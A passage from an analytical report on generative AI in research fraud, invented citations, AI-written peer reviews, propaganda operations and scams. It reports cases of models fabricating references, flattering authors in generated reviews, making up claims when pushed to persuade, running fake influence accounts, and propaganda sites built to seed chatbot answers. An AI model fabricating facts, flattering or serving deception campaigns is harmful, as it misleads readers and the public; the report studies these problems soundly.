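Paper mills can download real data instead of inventing them. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years and publishes hundreds of variables for free. Software packages load these data directly into a statistics program. Somebody who wants a paper can test whether a condition such as depression is associated with a possible predictor such as vitamin D, then change one of the two for the next paper.

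*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that found 341 papers of this kind. An average of 4 a year were published from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The jump to 33 came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the free data and software were probably enough to start the surge. Chatbots may have sped it up by writing the text, but Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI use.

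The statistics in such papers can be correct and still mislead. Researchers usually call a link significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a link at least this strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if none existed. Someone who tests 100 factors that have no link to depression will therefore find about five "significant" ones by chance, and can write a paper on each.

Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for multiple testing to 28 papers, each of which linked depression to a different predictor or measure. The correction ranks the 28 p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by about 110 and divides it by its rank. A study of muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008, which tied for 14th and 15th place. The correction raised it to 0.008 × 110 / 15, or 0.059, which is not significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant. The true number may be lower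 still, because nobody knows how many other predictors researchers tested without publishing the results.

Authors can also try different years of data. Of 14 papers about one index of inflammation, only four used all the years then available. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other using data from 2017–2020, although NHANES had data for 1999–2020.

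A reviewer who receives one of these manuscripts sees real data and a correct calculation. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to know about the 27 other papers or about unreported analyses. Byrne and Stender (2025) note in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. Suchak and colleagues suggest that editors reject formulaic papers before review, and offer a standard rejection letter. Rejecting papers this way takes minutes instead of hours, but it would also turn away some sound findings, such as the 13 links that survived.

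The study documents mass-produced papers with weak statistics, not fabrication. Suchak and colleagues explicitly avoid attributing individual papers to mills, and some authors may have copied a method used in papers that journals kept accepting.

### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are better evidence of AI use. A person in a hurry may get a page number wrong or misdescribe a source, but the source usually exists. A model can invent a paper with a plausible title, a believable date and well-known researchers in the right field listed as authors.

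Even careful users can miss a fabricated reference. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told the Chinese journalist 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz checked all the references because models are known to hallucinate, but the journal's editor found one that did not exist.

Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share containing an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports a total of 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of these papers.

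Most cases look like carelessness. In 91% of the affected papers, only one or two references were invented, and Topaz thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who had not checked a model's output. A few cases look worse. In one cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. One journal published 11 papers within a year that covered unrelated subjects and contained 15 invented references in total, and two names kept recurring in their bylines. The audit could not determine the cause of any single case. Practical Neurology also points out that the audit tested how often the flagged references were really invented, but not how many invented references it missed.

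*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 2025 papers in four collections contained 146,932 invented references. The researchers looked up the titles of 111 million references in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for any they hadn't found. Some real references always fail to match because of odd formatting or obscure sources, but the share that failed stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers attribute the rise to language models.

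Zhao and colleagues' estimate for journal papers in PubMed Central is equivalent to about one invented reference for every seven papers in August 2025. Topaz's audit found about one for every 176 papers in early 2026. The audit's figure is probably lower mainly because it checked only references with a PubMed identification number, which invented papers seldom have. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount, because it estimates a total without establishing that any particular reference is false. If authors began citing more real sources that are missing from the databases, it would count those too.

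Smaller studies in which people checked the results by hand also found an increase. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At the largest conference in its sample, the number of these references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting.

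Zhao and colleagues also found that a few bad papers did not account for most of the increase. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which at least half the references failed to match rose by only 0.018 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 1.43 points. This pattern points more to authors who accept a model's suggestions without looking them up than to mills. It doesn't rule out mills, though, since they may also invent only one or two references per paper.

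The people who wrote these papers tended to be inexperienced, and their output had grown quickly. The table compares them with people who wrote similar papers in the same field at the same time. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN carry preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review.

| Collection | References that seem invented, August 2025 | Earlier papers by the last-named author | Growth in output up to 2025, relative to similar authors |
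|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 62% fewer | 1.93 times |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 63% fewer | 2.22 times |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 1.91% | 73% fewer | 3.13 times |
| PubMed Central (journal papers) | 0.27% | 27% fewer | 1.33 times |

These figures are the most direct evidence that careless authors produce a growing share of papers. But someone who writes ten papers in a year has more chances to include an invented reference than someone who writes two, so the method may have selected authors whose output was growing fast. The researchers also did not follow anyone's career. A longer list of publications probably helps with jobs and grants, but nobody has measured how much these authors gained from theirs.

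Moderators and journals caught few of the errors. arXiv moderators rejected manuscripts with invented references more often than other manuscripts, yet an estimated 79% of such references still passed moderation. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their unmatched references remained.

By November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". That would remove the easiest error to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations of real papers are the bigger problem. A reader can confirm in seconds that a paper exists, but has to read it to check whether it supports the claim.

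### More papers, and a lost signal

Many researchers use a model only to improve their prose, and some gain a great deal from it honestly. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To recognise AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often words appeared in the originals and in the rewritten versions. They could then estimate whether a later abstract's wording was closer to the originals or to the rewritten versions.

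They counted authors as AI users from their first abstract that passed a set threshold. They then compared how many preprints these authors posted each month, before and after that abstract, with the output of similar authors who had not started using AI. The table gives the increase relative to the authors who had not started.

| Archive | All AI users | Users with East Asian names | Users with Caucasian names |
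|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% | 25.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 70.9% | 41.5% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |

The increase was largest, at about 89%, for authors on bioRxiv and SSRN who had Asian names and worked in Asia. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the difference to language. People who learned English late take much longer to write a paper in it, so a model saves them more time. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern appears in all three archives.

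The study does not prove that AI caused the increase. An author's starting date is by definition a month when they posted a preprint, and people may start using AI just as they become busier. The detector also misses authors who heavily rewrite a model's prose. The increase remained when the researchers changed the method and the threshold, though its size varied.

They also examined whether polished writing still indicates good research. They measured each text's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR),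 a leading machine learning conference.

The most likely explanation is that polished prose no longer takes effort, as with job proposals on Freelancer.com. Authors with little to report may also leave more of the writing to the model. However, reviewers who dislike prose that sounds machine-written could account for part of the pattern, and many preprints from 2023 and 2024 had not had time to reach a journal by June 2024. The reversal concerns differences among AI-assisted papers, so it does not mean that such papers are worse on average.

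Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may look at the authors' names and universities instead. That would hurt many of the people AI had just helped, since a little-known researcher in Hanoi may now write as well as a famous one at Harvard but still lacks a well-known name and university.

AI may also have improved what honest authors read. Authors were 12% more likely to cite books after they began using it, and they cited slightly newer and less famous work. In papers with invented references, however, Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references favoured prominent researchers. Perhaps AI helps people who use it to search for sources and then read them, while people who paste in a model's suggestions get the names that appear most often in its training data.

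Generative AI has made writing faster, but it does not appear to have changed science fundamentally yet. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reached that conclusion after examining the language, topics and structure of about 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025.

### Reviewers who do not read

Every additional paper needs reviewers. ICLR received 7,243 submissions for 2024 and 19,490 for 2026, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025). Each paper received about four reviews in both years, so the number of reviews rose from roughly 28,000 to 75,800. At four hours per review, the additional reviews alone would take more than 190,000 hours.

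Most of this growth cannot come from generated papers. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reports that Pangram Labs, the detection company that works with NewsGuard, ran its software on all the 2026 submissions and reviews and found that only 9% of the papers were more than half AI text. Without those papers, the conference would still have had about 2.4 times as many submissions as in 2024, partly because AI research has boomed.

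The reviewers had used AI far more freely. Pangram classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. When the company tested the same software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it labelled none of them fully generated. Pangram sells this software, but the test makes many false accusations unlikely. The software may well have undercounted, since *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that some clearly generated reviews seem to have escaped detection.

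A reviewer who has a model write the review fits the description of a careless user. Reviewers are usually anonymous and unpaid, so they lose little by submitting a bad review. If generating one takes ten minutes instead of four hours, those 15,899 reviews saved reviewers about 61,000 hours. The burden fell on the authors and the conference. Generated reviews were longer but contained less, and one author received 40 generated questions. ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use AI only if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

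Generated reviews also gave higher scores, while papers with more AI text received lower ones. Emi suspects that models flatter authors in reviews as they flatter users in conversation. Earlier analyses conflict on the link between AI use and scores, but if generated reviews do give higher scores, a weak paper has a better chance when its reviewers don't read it. The detector doesn't show how many reviewers read the paper and used a model only to write the review.

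Editors cannot easily tell which of these generated reviews are good. As the economist Alex Imas, quoted by Emi, points out, someone has to review the paper to find out.

### Whether the cost of writing was a filter

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) attributes these changes to the relative effort of writing and checking papers. Producing a plausible paper used to take expertise, data and a lot of time, which discouraged many people who had nothing to report. Peer review worked tolerably well because this difficulty had already filtered the submissions. AI has removed much of the difficulty without making papers much easier to check.

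In this account, the time a field needs for checking is the time it takes to check one paper multiplied by the number of papers, and the system works only while the community has that much time. If ICLR had relied on the same reviewers in 2026 as in 2024, each would have had to spend 63% less time per paper. In practice, a growing field also gains reviewers, though the newest are often the least experienced.

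The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found supports this diagnosis, because a signal that depended on effort stopped working when the effort fell. Paper mills fit the diagnosis less well. Their output was already doubling every 1.5 years when people still wrote the manuscripts, so the filter never stopped anyone who could pay a mill. The filter also kept out good work, because part of what Ma calls a filter was the difficulty of writing in a foreign language. Researchers who no longer face that difficulty are among those who now submit more.

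Invented references are even harder to explain by the effort of checking. Looking up a title takes seconds, and a program can do it, yet most invented references reached print. Journals evidently had too little reason to look. A journal that charges authors for publication collects its fee whether or not the references exist, and it rarely suffers from the confusion that follows. Making checks easier helps only if someone is harmed enough by the errors to carry out the checks.

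### Blueprints

Ma's remedy is to make papers easier to check. Reviewers and other readers have to work out which claims a paper makes, where the evidence for each one is and what the authors have assumed without saying so. The authors knew all this when they wrote the paper, but much of it is hard to see in ordinary prose. Ma proposes that they also publish a "blueprint" that records the argument as a diagram of linked parts. The idea comes from Lean, whose users split long proofs into small statements that different people can work on.

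A blueprint of the study on muscle mass and depression might begin with the claim that people with less muscle are more often depressed. A link marked "supports" would connect the claim to its evidence, the p-value of 0.008. Another link would connect it to an assumption, such as that the authors had tested no other predictor. A reviewer who doubted that assumption could attach a "risk" to the claim, pointing to the other 27 studies, and the authors would have to answer it or mark the claim as less certain. Software can warn about some faults, such as a claim that the authors call supported but haven't linked to any evidence.

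The authors do this work once, and every later reader saves time. Suppose a blueprint takes six hours to make and saves each of four reviewers one hour. It then takes two hours more than it saves, unless later readers use it too. If ten later readers each save half an hour, it saves three hours overall. Many papers never have ten readers who check them that closely, and the authors still spend the six hours themselves.

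Ma expects AI to do much of the structuring, which would reduce the work for careful and careless authors alike. A tidy blueprint would then soon be as weak a sign of care as tidy prose is now. It could still be useful, because it commits the author to specific claims that a reviewer can check one at a time. Ma accepts that a dishonest author could generate a plausible blueprint, and argues only that some inconsistencies would be easier to find.

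A consistent lie would remain hard to find. If a mill invents a table of measurements, the blueprint will correctly show that the table supports the claim, but not whether anyone took the measurements. The formulaic NHANES papers would also pass if they left out the tests that failed. Blueprints would probably help most with honest but muddled papers, whose evidence is real but doesn't quite support the conclusion.

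Ma has built a working prototype but calls the expected saving a hypothesis. Ma plans to test it in future work by comparing how long reviewers take and what errors they find with ordinary papers and with blueprints.

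## What have propagandists and scammers gained?

Propagandists and scammers, unlike a paper mill's clients, usually need somebody to believe them. They don't need their output to be true, so they avoid most of the work of checking it. But a propagandist also has to reach an audience, and a scammer has to keep each victim talking until they pay. Generating text more easily helps them a great deal only if writing was what held them back.

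### The cost of checking a false article

*VEX-Bench* tested seven models with requests for false articles on 60 subjects, in fields such as health, politics and finance. Half of the requests were to invent a story, and the other half were to twist a genuine article. Each request was made in seven ways, which came to 5,880 attempts across the models, some of which produced no article. When asked directly for an invented story, the models refused about two-thirds of the time.

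A Claude agent with web search then tried to check the finished articles. The table gives average costs for four of the seven models and for all seven together.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing, US cents | Checking, US cents | Checking cost divided by writing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
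| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| All seven | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio varies mainly because writing an article costs over thirty times as much with some models as with others. Checking always cost between 15 and 22 cents. Web searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of that, so a cheaper search service would narrow the gap considerably. The writing costs leave out failed attempts, but a propagandist who needed three tries per article would still pay less than 5 cents.

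These prices cover only the machines' work. The researchers did not time human fact-checkers. Two people rated how hard 100 of the articles would be to check, but they judged by appearance and looked nothing up. If a fact-checker on $20 an hour needs half an hour for an article, the check costs $10, or about 690 times the average cost of writing it. The 18 cents also pays only for an attempt to check an article. The agent could search only public web pages, so it could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data.

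The invented articles tended to combine real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with experts who do not exist. In the flooded town, such an article might quote an invented chemist at the real water company. A reader who looked up the company would find it and might not check whether the chemist existed.

The researchers did not show the articles to an audience, so their figures do not measure how many people would believe them. The difference in cost becomes a burden only once false articles reach people, because unseen articles don't need checking. Even then, one published fact-check can serve thousands of readers.

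### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on how AI changes a propagandist's work comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. A Russian-linked operation ran the site and made up its journalists. Most of the articles were filler that made the site look genuine. The operators mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these, which claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

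Until September 2023, the operators copied their filler almost word for word from other sites. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could date the change to 20 September because the operators had left some of the model's notes in the published text. One note was a disclaimer that the article did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News, the source of the story.

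The researchers compared 22,889 articles from before and after the site's operators adopted AI. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dipped in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, and a standard measure of how many topics an article mixes rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The operators had relied on a few highly partisan sites whose articles already had the right tone. With a model to translate and add the slant, they could also use Russian state media and mainstream American news.

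In an experiment, 880 US adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from one period or the other. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim of what they read. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period their articles came from.

The operators cannot have saved much time per article, because copying an article takes almost no time either. They gained text that a search engine could not trace to its source, on subjects they chose and with the slant they wanted. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else changed in September 2023, such as the number of staff. With only ten articles from each period, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in persuasiveness.

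The study does not report how many people read the rewritten filler. Alongside the site, a wider network of social media accounts and news outlets in several countries spread the invented stories. AI may have helped the operation most after the BBC revealed DC Weekly's origins in December 2023. Within months, the operators had replaced the site with several similar ones posing as local news outlets in other American cities.

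### What recent operations used models for

Model providers can see some of what propagandists do because some propagandists use their products. OpenAI publishes reports on the accounts it bans and rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far content spreads rather than how many people it convinces. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread. Category 3 operations reach several communities on several platforms, and category 4 operations reach mainstream media.

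The table draws on three of these reports, all published by OpenAI in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August).

| Operation | What the operators used ChatGPT for | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina (February) | Short news articles, translations and comments | A few reactions per Facebook post, but some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
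| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa (February) | Long articles and social media posts | Up to 3,000 followers per Facebook page, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts for the Russian network Rybar and other accounts (February) | Posts and batches of comments | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers | High 3 |
| Two Chinese campaigns, one on data centres and one on tariffs (June) | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
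| A fake think tank promoted from Russia (August) | Posts promoting its website | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |

In the Rybar case, which comes close to a controlled experiment, one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets took the same effort to write, so the size of the existing audience probably explains most of the difference.

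In October 2026 OpenAI reported two campaigns that had spread further, one Russian and one Iranian. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated one campaign 4 and the other 5, and calls them the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported. That description is debatable because OpenAI had already given two low category 4 ratings in February, but none of the three earlier reports contains a 5.

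AI text seems to have been a fairly small part of the Russian campaign. Its operators set up a fake research centre on relations between India and Latin America and hired local people to work for it. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), these employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and they produced much of the centre's published work through original research. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as making fake leaked documents. The think tank in the August report relied on stolen work instead. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's writing.

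Large operations also still employ many people. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI concluded from the reports that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Even before generative AI, writing may not have been most of the work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 during the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week. That is about 2.5 items per person per week, whereas the press reports behind Musser's cost model describe writers producing at least five posts an hour. Either the count misses most of the agency's output or its staff spent most of their time on something other than writing.

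Other observers also report wide adoption and modest results. According to the NBC News story *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), the analytics company Graphika studied nine ongoing campaigns, some of them state-sponsored, and found that all of them used generative AI, often with poor results. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains for attackers but no breakthrough capabilities for influence operations. The May edition (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale application" of models in attackers' work, a broader category that includes hacking.

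AI may matter more to newcomers than to large state operations. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) believes AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns. The Chinese campaign about data centres fits this description, since it probably came from a private company working for provincial governments, but it had almost no audience.

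These reports cover only operations that were caught using the reporting company's products. China's "cyber special operations" also ran Chinese models on their own computers, where no foreign provider could monitor them. Providers also have reasons to show that they catch abusers and that the abuse did little harm. But OpenAI judged reach partly from public view and follower counts, which outsiders can often check.

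### The case that writing was never the obstacle

Narayanan and Kapoor called ChatGPT a bullshit generator in 2022, but since 2023 they have argued that AI changes little for propagandists. They point out that producing a false story was always easy, and that the hard part is getting people to see and believe it. In December 2024 they published an analysis of 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world. About half involved no intent to deceive. In the deceptive cases, they argued, someone could have made similar content without AI at modest cost, for example by hiring an actor or editing a photograph.

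They also doubt that propaganda needs to be high quality. People tend to accept political falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so a crudely edited video or a real photograph with a false caption is often enough. A more realistic fake then adds little. By this argument, a propagandist who saves 90% on writing gains little if nobody reads the result.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2023 that extra misinformation mostly competes with existing misinformation. Most people see little of it, and a small minority who look for it consume most of it. That minority could already find more than it had time to read. The researchers think better-quality misinformation would change little for similar reasons. They also think personalised messages would have limited effects, because persuading people is difficult and the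 propagandist still has to reach each person.

Suppose someone looks at 50 posts a day, two of which are false. If the number of false posts in the world grows tenfold and this person still looks at 50 posts a day, the number of false ones they see may stay at two, provided they choose what to read or a platform ranks posts by what similar people liked. If posts appeared in proportion to how many exist, they would see almost 15 false ones. The argument from demand therefore depends on how well people and platforms select. On Deezer they seem to select well, since AI tracks get few streams despite their large share of uploads. Google News did worse when it recommended Brown Brothers Media's articles.

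The six tweets and the Chinese campaigns that hardly anyone noticed support the argument about distribution. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. However, both arguments treat production and distribution as separate. AI can also help propagandists distribute their content, by running accounts or supplying material to busy editors or chatbots.

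### Accounts and editors

A fake account needs a history before anyone will follow it. The operators of the Argentine campaign were told to post 20 times a day from each account, which comes to 2,000 posts a day for 100 accounts. At 15 posts an hour, the midpoint of Musser's range, 17 people would have to write full-time to produce that many. A model can produce them in minutes, so a small firm can now afford to keep 100 accounts active for months.

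Anthropic described an operation of this kind in April 2025. A firm that sold influence to clients in several countries used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seemed to want a lasting presence more than sudden success. If such accounts slowly gather followers, this year's views will underestimate their value, although platforms can delete the accounts before they grow.

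Propagandists can reach an audience faster by getting editors to publish their articles. The pro-Russian campaign in Africa had few followers of its own, but news sites in several countries published its articles. Many carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. The Iranian campaign also used invented journalists to place articles. OpenAI described both campaigns in its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

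In these cases an editor has to do the checking, and one who skips it gives the propagandist a free audience. A fluent article by an apparent expert appeals to a small newsroom with space to fill. Checking Godsin would not have taken long, because neither Norway's national research database nor the university's library has any record of him. The editors could probably have checked but seem to have had little reason to, as with invented references in scientific papers. OpenAI could not establish how outlets came to accept such articles, so some may have known what they were publishing or been paid to publish it.

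### Propaganda written for chatbots

Chatbots that search the web can pass on propaganda to people who would never visit a propagandist's site. The best-known attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. The sites publish several million articles a year but have few readers. According to NewsGuard, some of the English-language sites had only about 1,000 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspect that the network is aimed mainly at search engines and language models.

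The success of a Moscow-based propaganda network in influencing chatbots is disputed. NewsGuard's audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit used 15 claims that the network was known to spread. Some questions were neutral, but others assumed that the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write an article supporting it.

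Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different result in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. They asked four chatbots 13 questions and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned a Pravda site, sometimes to warn about it. References to Pravda sites appeared mostly when a question closely matched a story that reliable outlets had not covered, which the researchers call a data void. They think the sites appeared because the chatbots found almost nothing else to cite, rather than because of successful manipulation.

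The two results are compatible because NewsGuard deliberately asked about the network's own stories, so its questions were more likely to fall into data voids. Its figure applies to people who ask about such stories, and the lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. Neither study measured how often people ask such questions. Data voids are still a problem for the argument from demand, because a person who asks an honest question about a rumour is not looking for misinformation. Volume also helps propagandists in data voids, since a network that publishes millions of articles is more likely to have one on any obscure subject.

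FDD (2026), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gives a much higher figure. In late 2025 its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts, and 57% of the answers cited what they classed as state-aligned propaganda. But the researchers had told the chatbots to cite sources, and their category includes the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, which was among the top sources along with Pravda. An answer that cites a state-funded outlet can also still be accurate.

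Other governments seem to have copied the method. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm set up while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 reports without bylines in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Like other pages written for chatbots, these reports do not need followers to have an effect. Ten analysts who each take a month per report would need ten months to write 100.

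### When the model holds the conversation

Every reader of the articles and posts described so far sees the same text. A chatbot can answer each person's objections, which a propagandist could previously do only by hiring someone to talk to them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well this works in a study published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. The researchers measured participants' agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and checked the accuracy of the models' claims.

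In direct comparisons, talking to a model moved opinions 41% to 52% further than reading a short text by the same model. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less, which supports what Simon, Altay and Mercier had said about personalisation. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or with statements that sounded like them.

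The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. One likely reason is that a model told to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones and makes up the rest. False claims did not seem to be more persuasive in themselves, since an instruction to make things up lowered accuracy without increasing persuasion.

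The result gives deceptive and careless campaigners an advantage over careful ones. If a campaign's chatbot makes 20 claims in a conversation and is 62% accurate, seven or eight of them are wrong. A careful campaign has to check its claims in advance or restrict the chatbot to an approved list, which leaves it with fewer claims to offer than a deceptive campaign that can use all 20. The people talking to the chatbot would have to check 20 claims in a few minutes, and the earlier experiments on trust suggest that most would not try.

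The participants had agreed to take part and were paid, so the study avoided the problem of distribution. Few people would choose to spend ten minutes discussing immigration with a stranger's chatbot. A propagandist could send messages from fake accounts, but most recipients would ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to outsiders, but much less to anyone who controls a chatbot that millions of people already use.

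### Why scammers used to drive sceptics away

Scammers need fewer believers than propagandists do, since the money from a handful of victims can cover the cost of a million messages. Until recently, their main expense was having a person answer everyone who replied. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this expense to explain why fraudsters who promised a share of a hidden fortune kept saying they were from Nigeria, although the story was already famous as a scam.

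Herley argued that an absurd story saves email scammers work. A believable email attracts many people who become suspicious before they pay, and the scammer wastes hours on each of them. An absurd one lets recipients screen themselves with little effort from the scammer, because it puts off nearly everybody except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a million emails. Each victim loses $2,000. Each reply costs $25 in time if a human scammer writes it and 50 cents if a model does.

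| Email | Replies | Victims | Income | Profit with human scammers | Profit with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 2,000 | 20 | $40,000 | –$10,000 | $39,000 |
| Absurd | 100 | 12 | $24,000 | $21,500 | $23,950 |

In this example, the believable email loses money when human scammers handle the replies, so they choose the absurd one. The believable email earns far more when a model handles the replies, and it becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than about $8.40. Scammers then have no reason to drive sceptics away, so they go after people whom the absurd story used to protect. The number of victims rises from 12 to 20, and the other 1,980 people who reply lose some time before they realise it is a scam.

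Scammers have automated only part of the conversation so far. In February 2026 OpenAI described a romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. Advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. Staff there used ChatGPT alongside automated messages to win the men's trust, then pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The chatbot handled the early stage, when most people drop out, so staff could concentrate on the men who remained.

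The scammers' own messages suggest that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. They still had to pay for advertisements, which they aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. When each new contact costs money, a scammer again has a reason to filter targets, now by wealth as well as gullibility. OpenAI considers a scam's distribution method important to its success, however much AI the scammers use.

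Models also remove a language barrier. In another scam from the same report, people posing as American lawyers offered to recover money that victims had lost to earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages and make their replies sound like a lawyer's. The saving on labour may be smaller than it looks, because many scam compounds in Southeast Asia pay their trafficked workers little or nothing. A lone fraudster probably gains more from a model than a compound does.

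### Phishing, spam and losses

Phishing messages try to get people to click on a harmful link or give away a password. The most useful trial compared AI with human experts. In late 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent them emails.

| Emails | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing emails | 12% |
| Personalised by human experts | 54% |
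| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with some human help | 56% |

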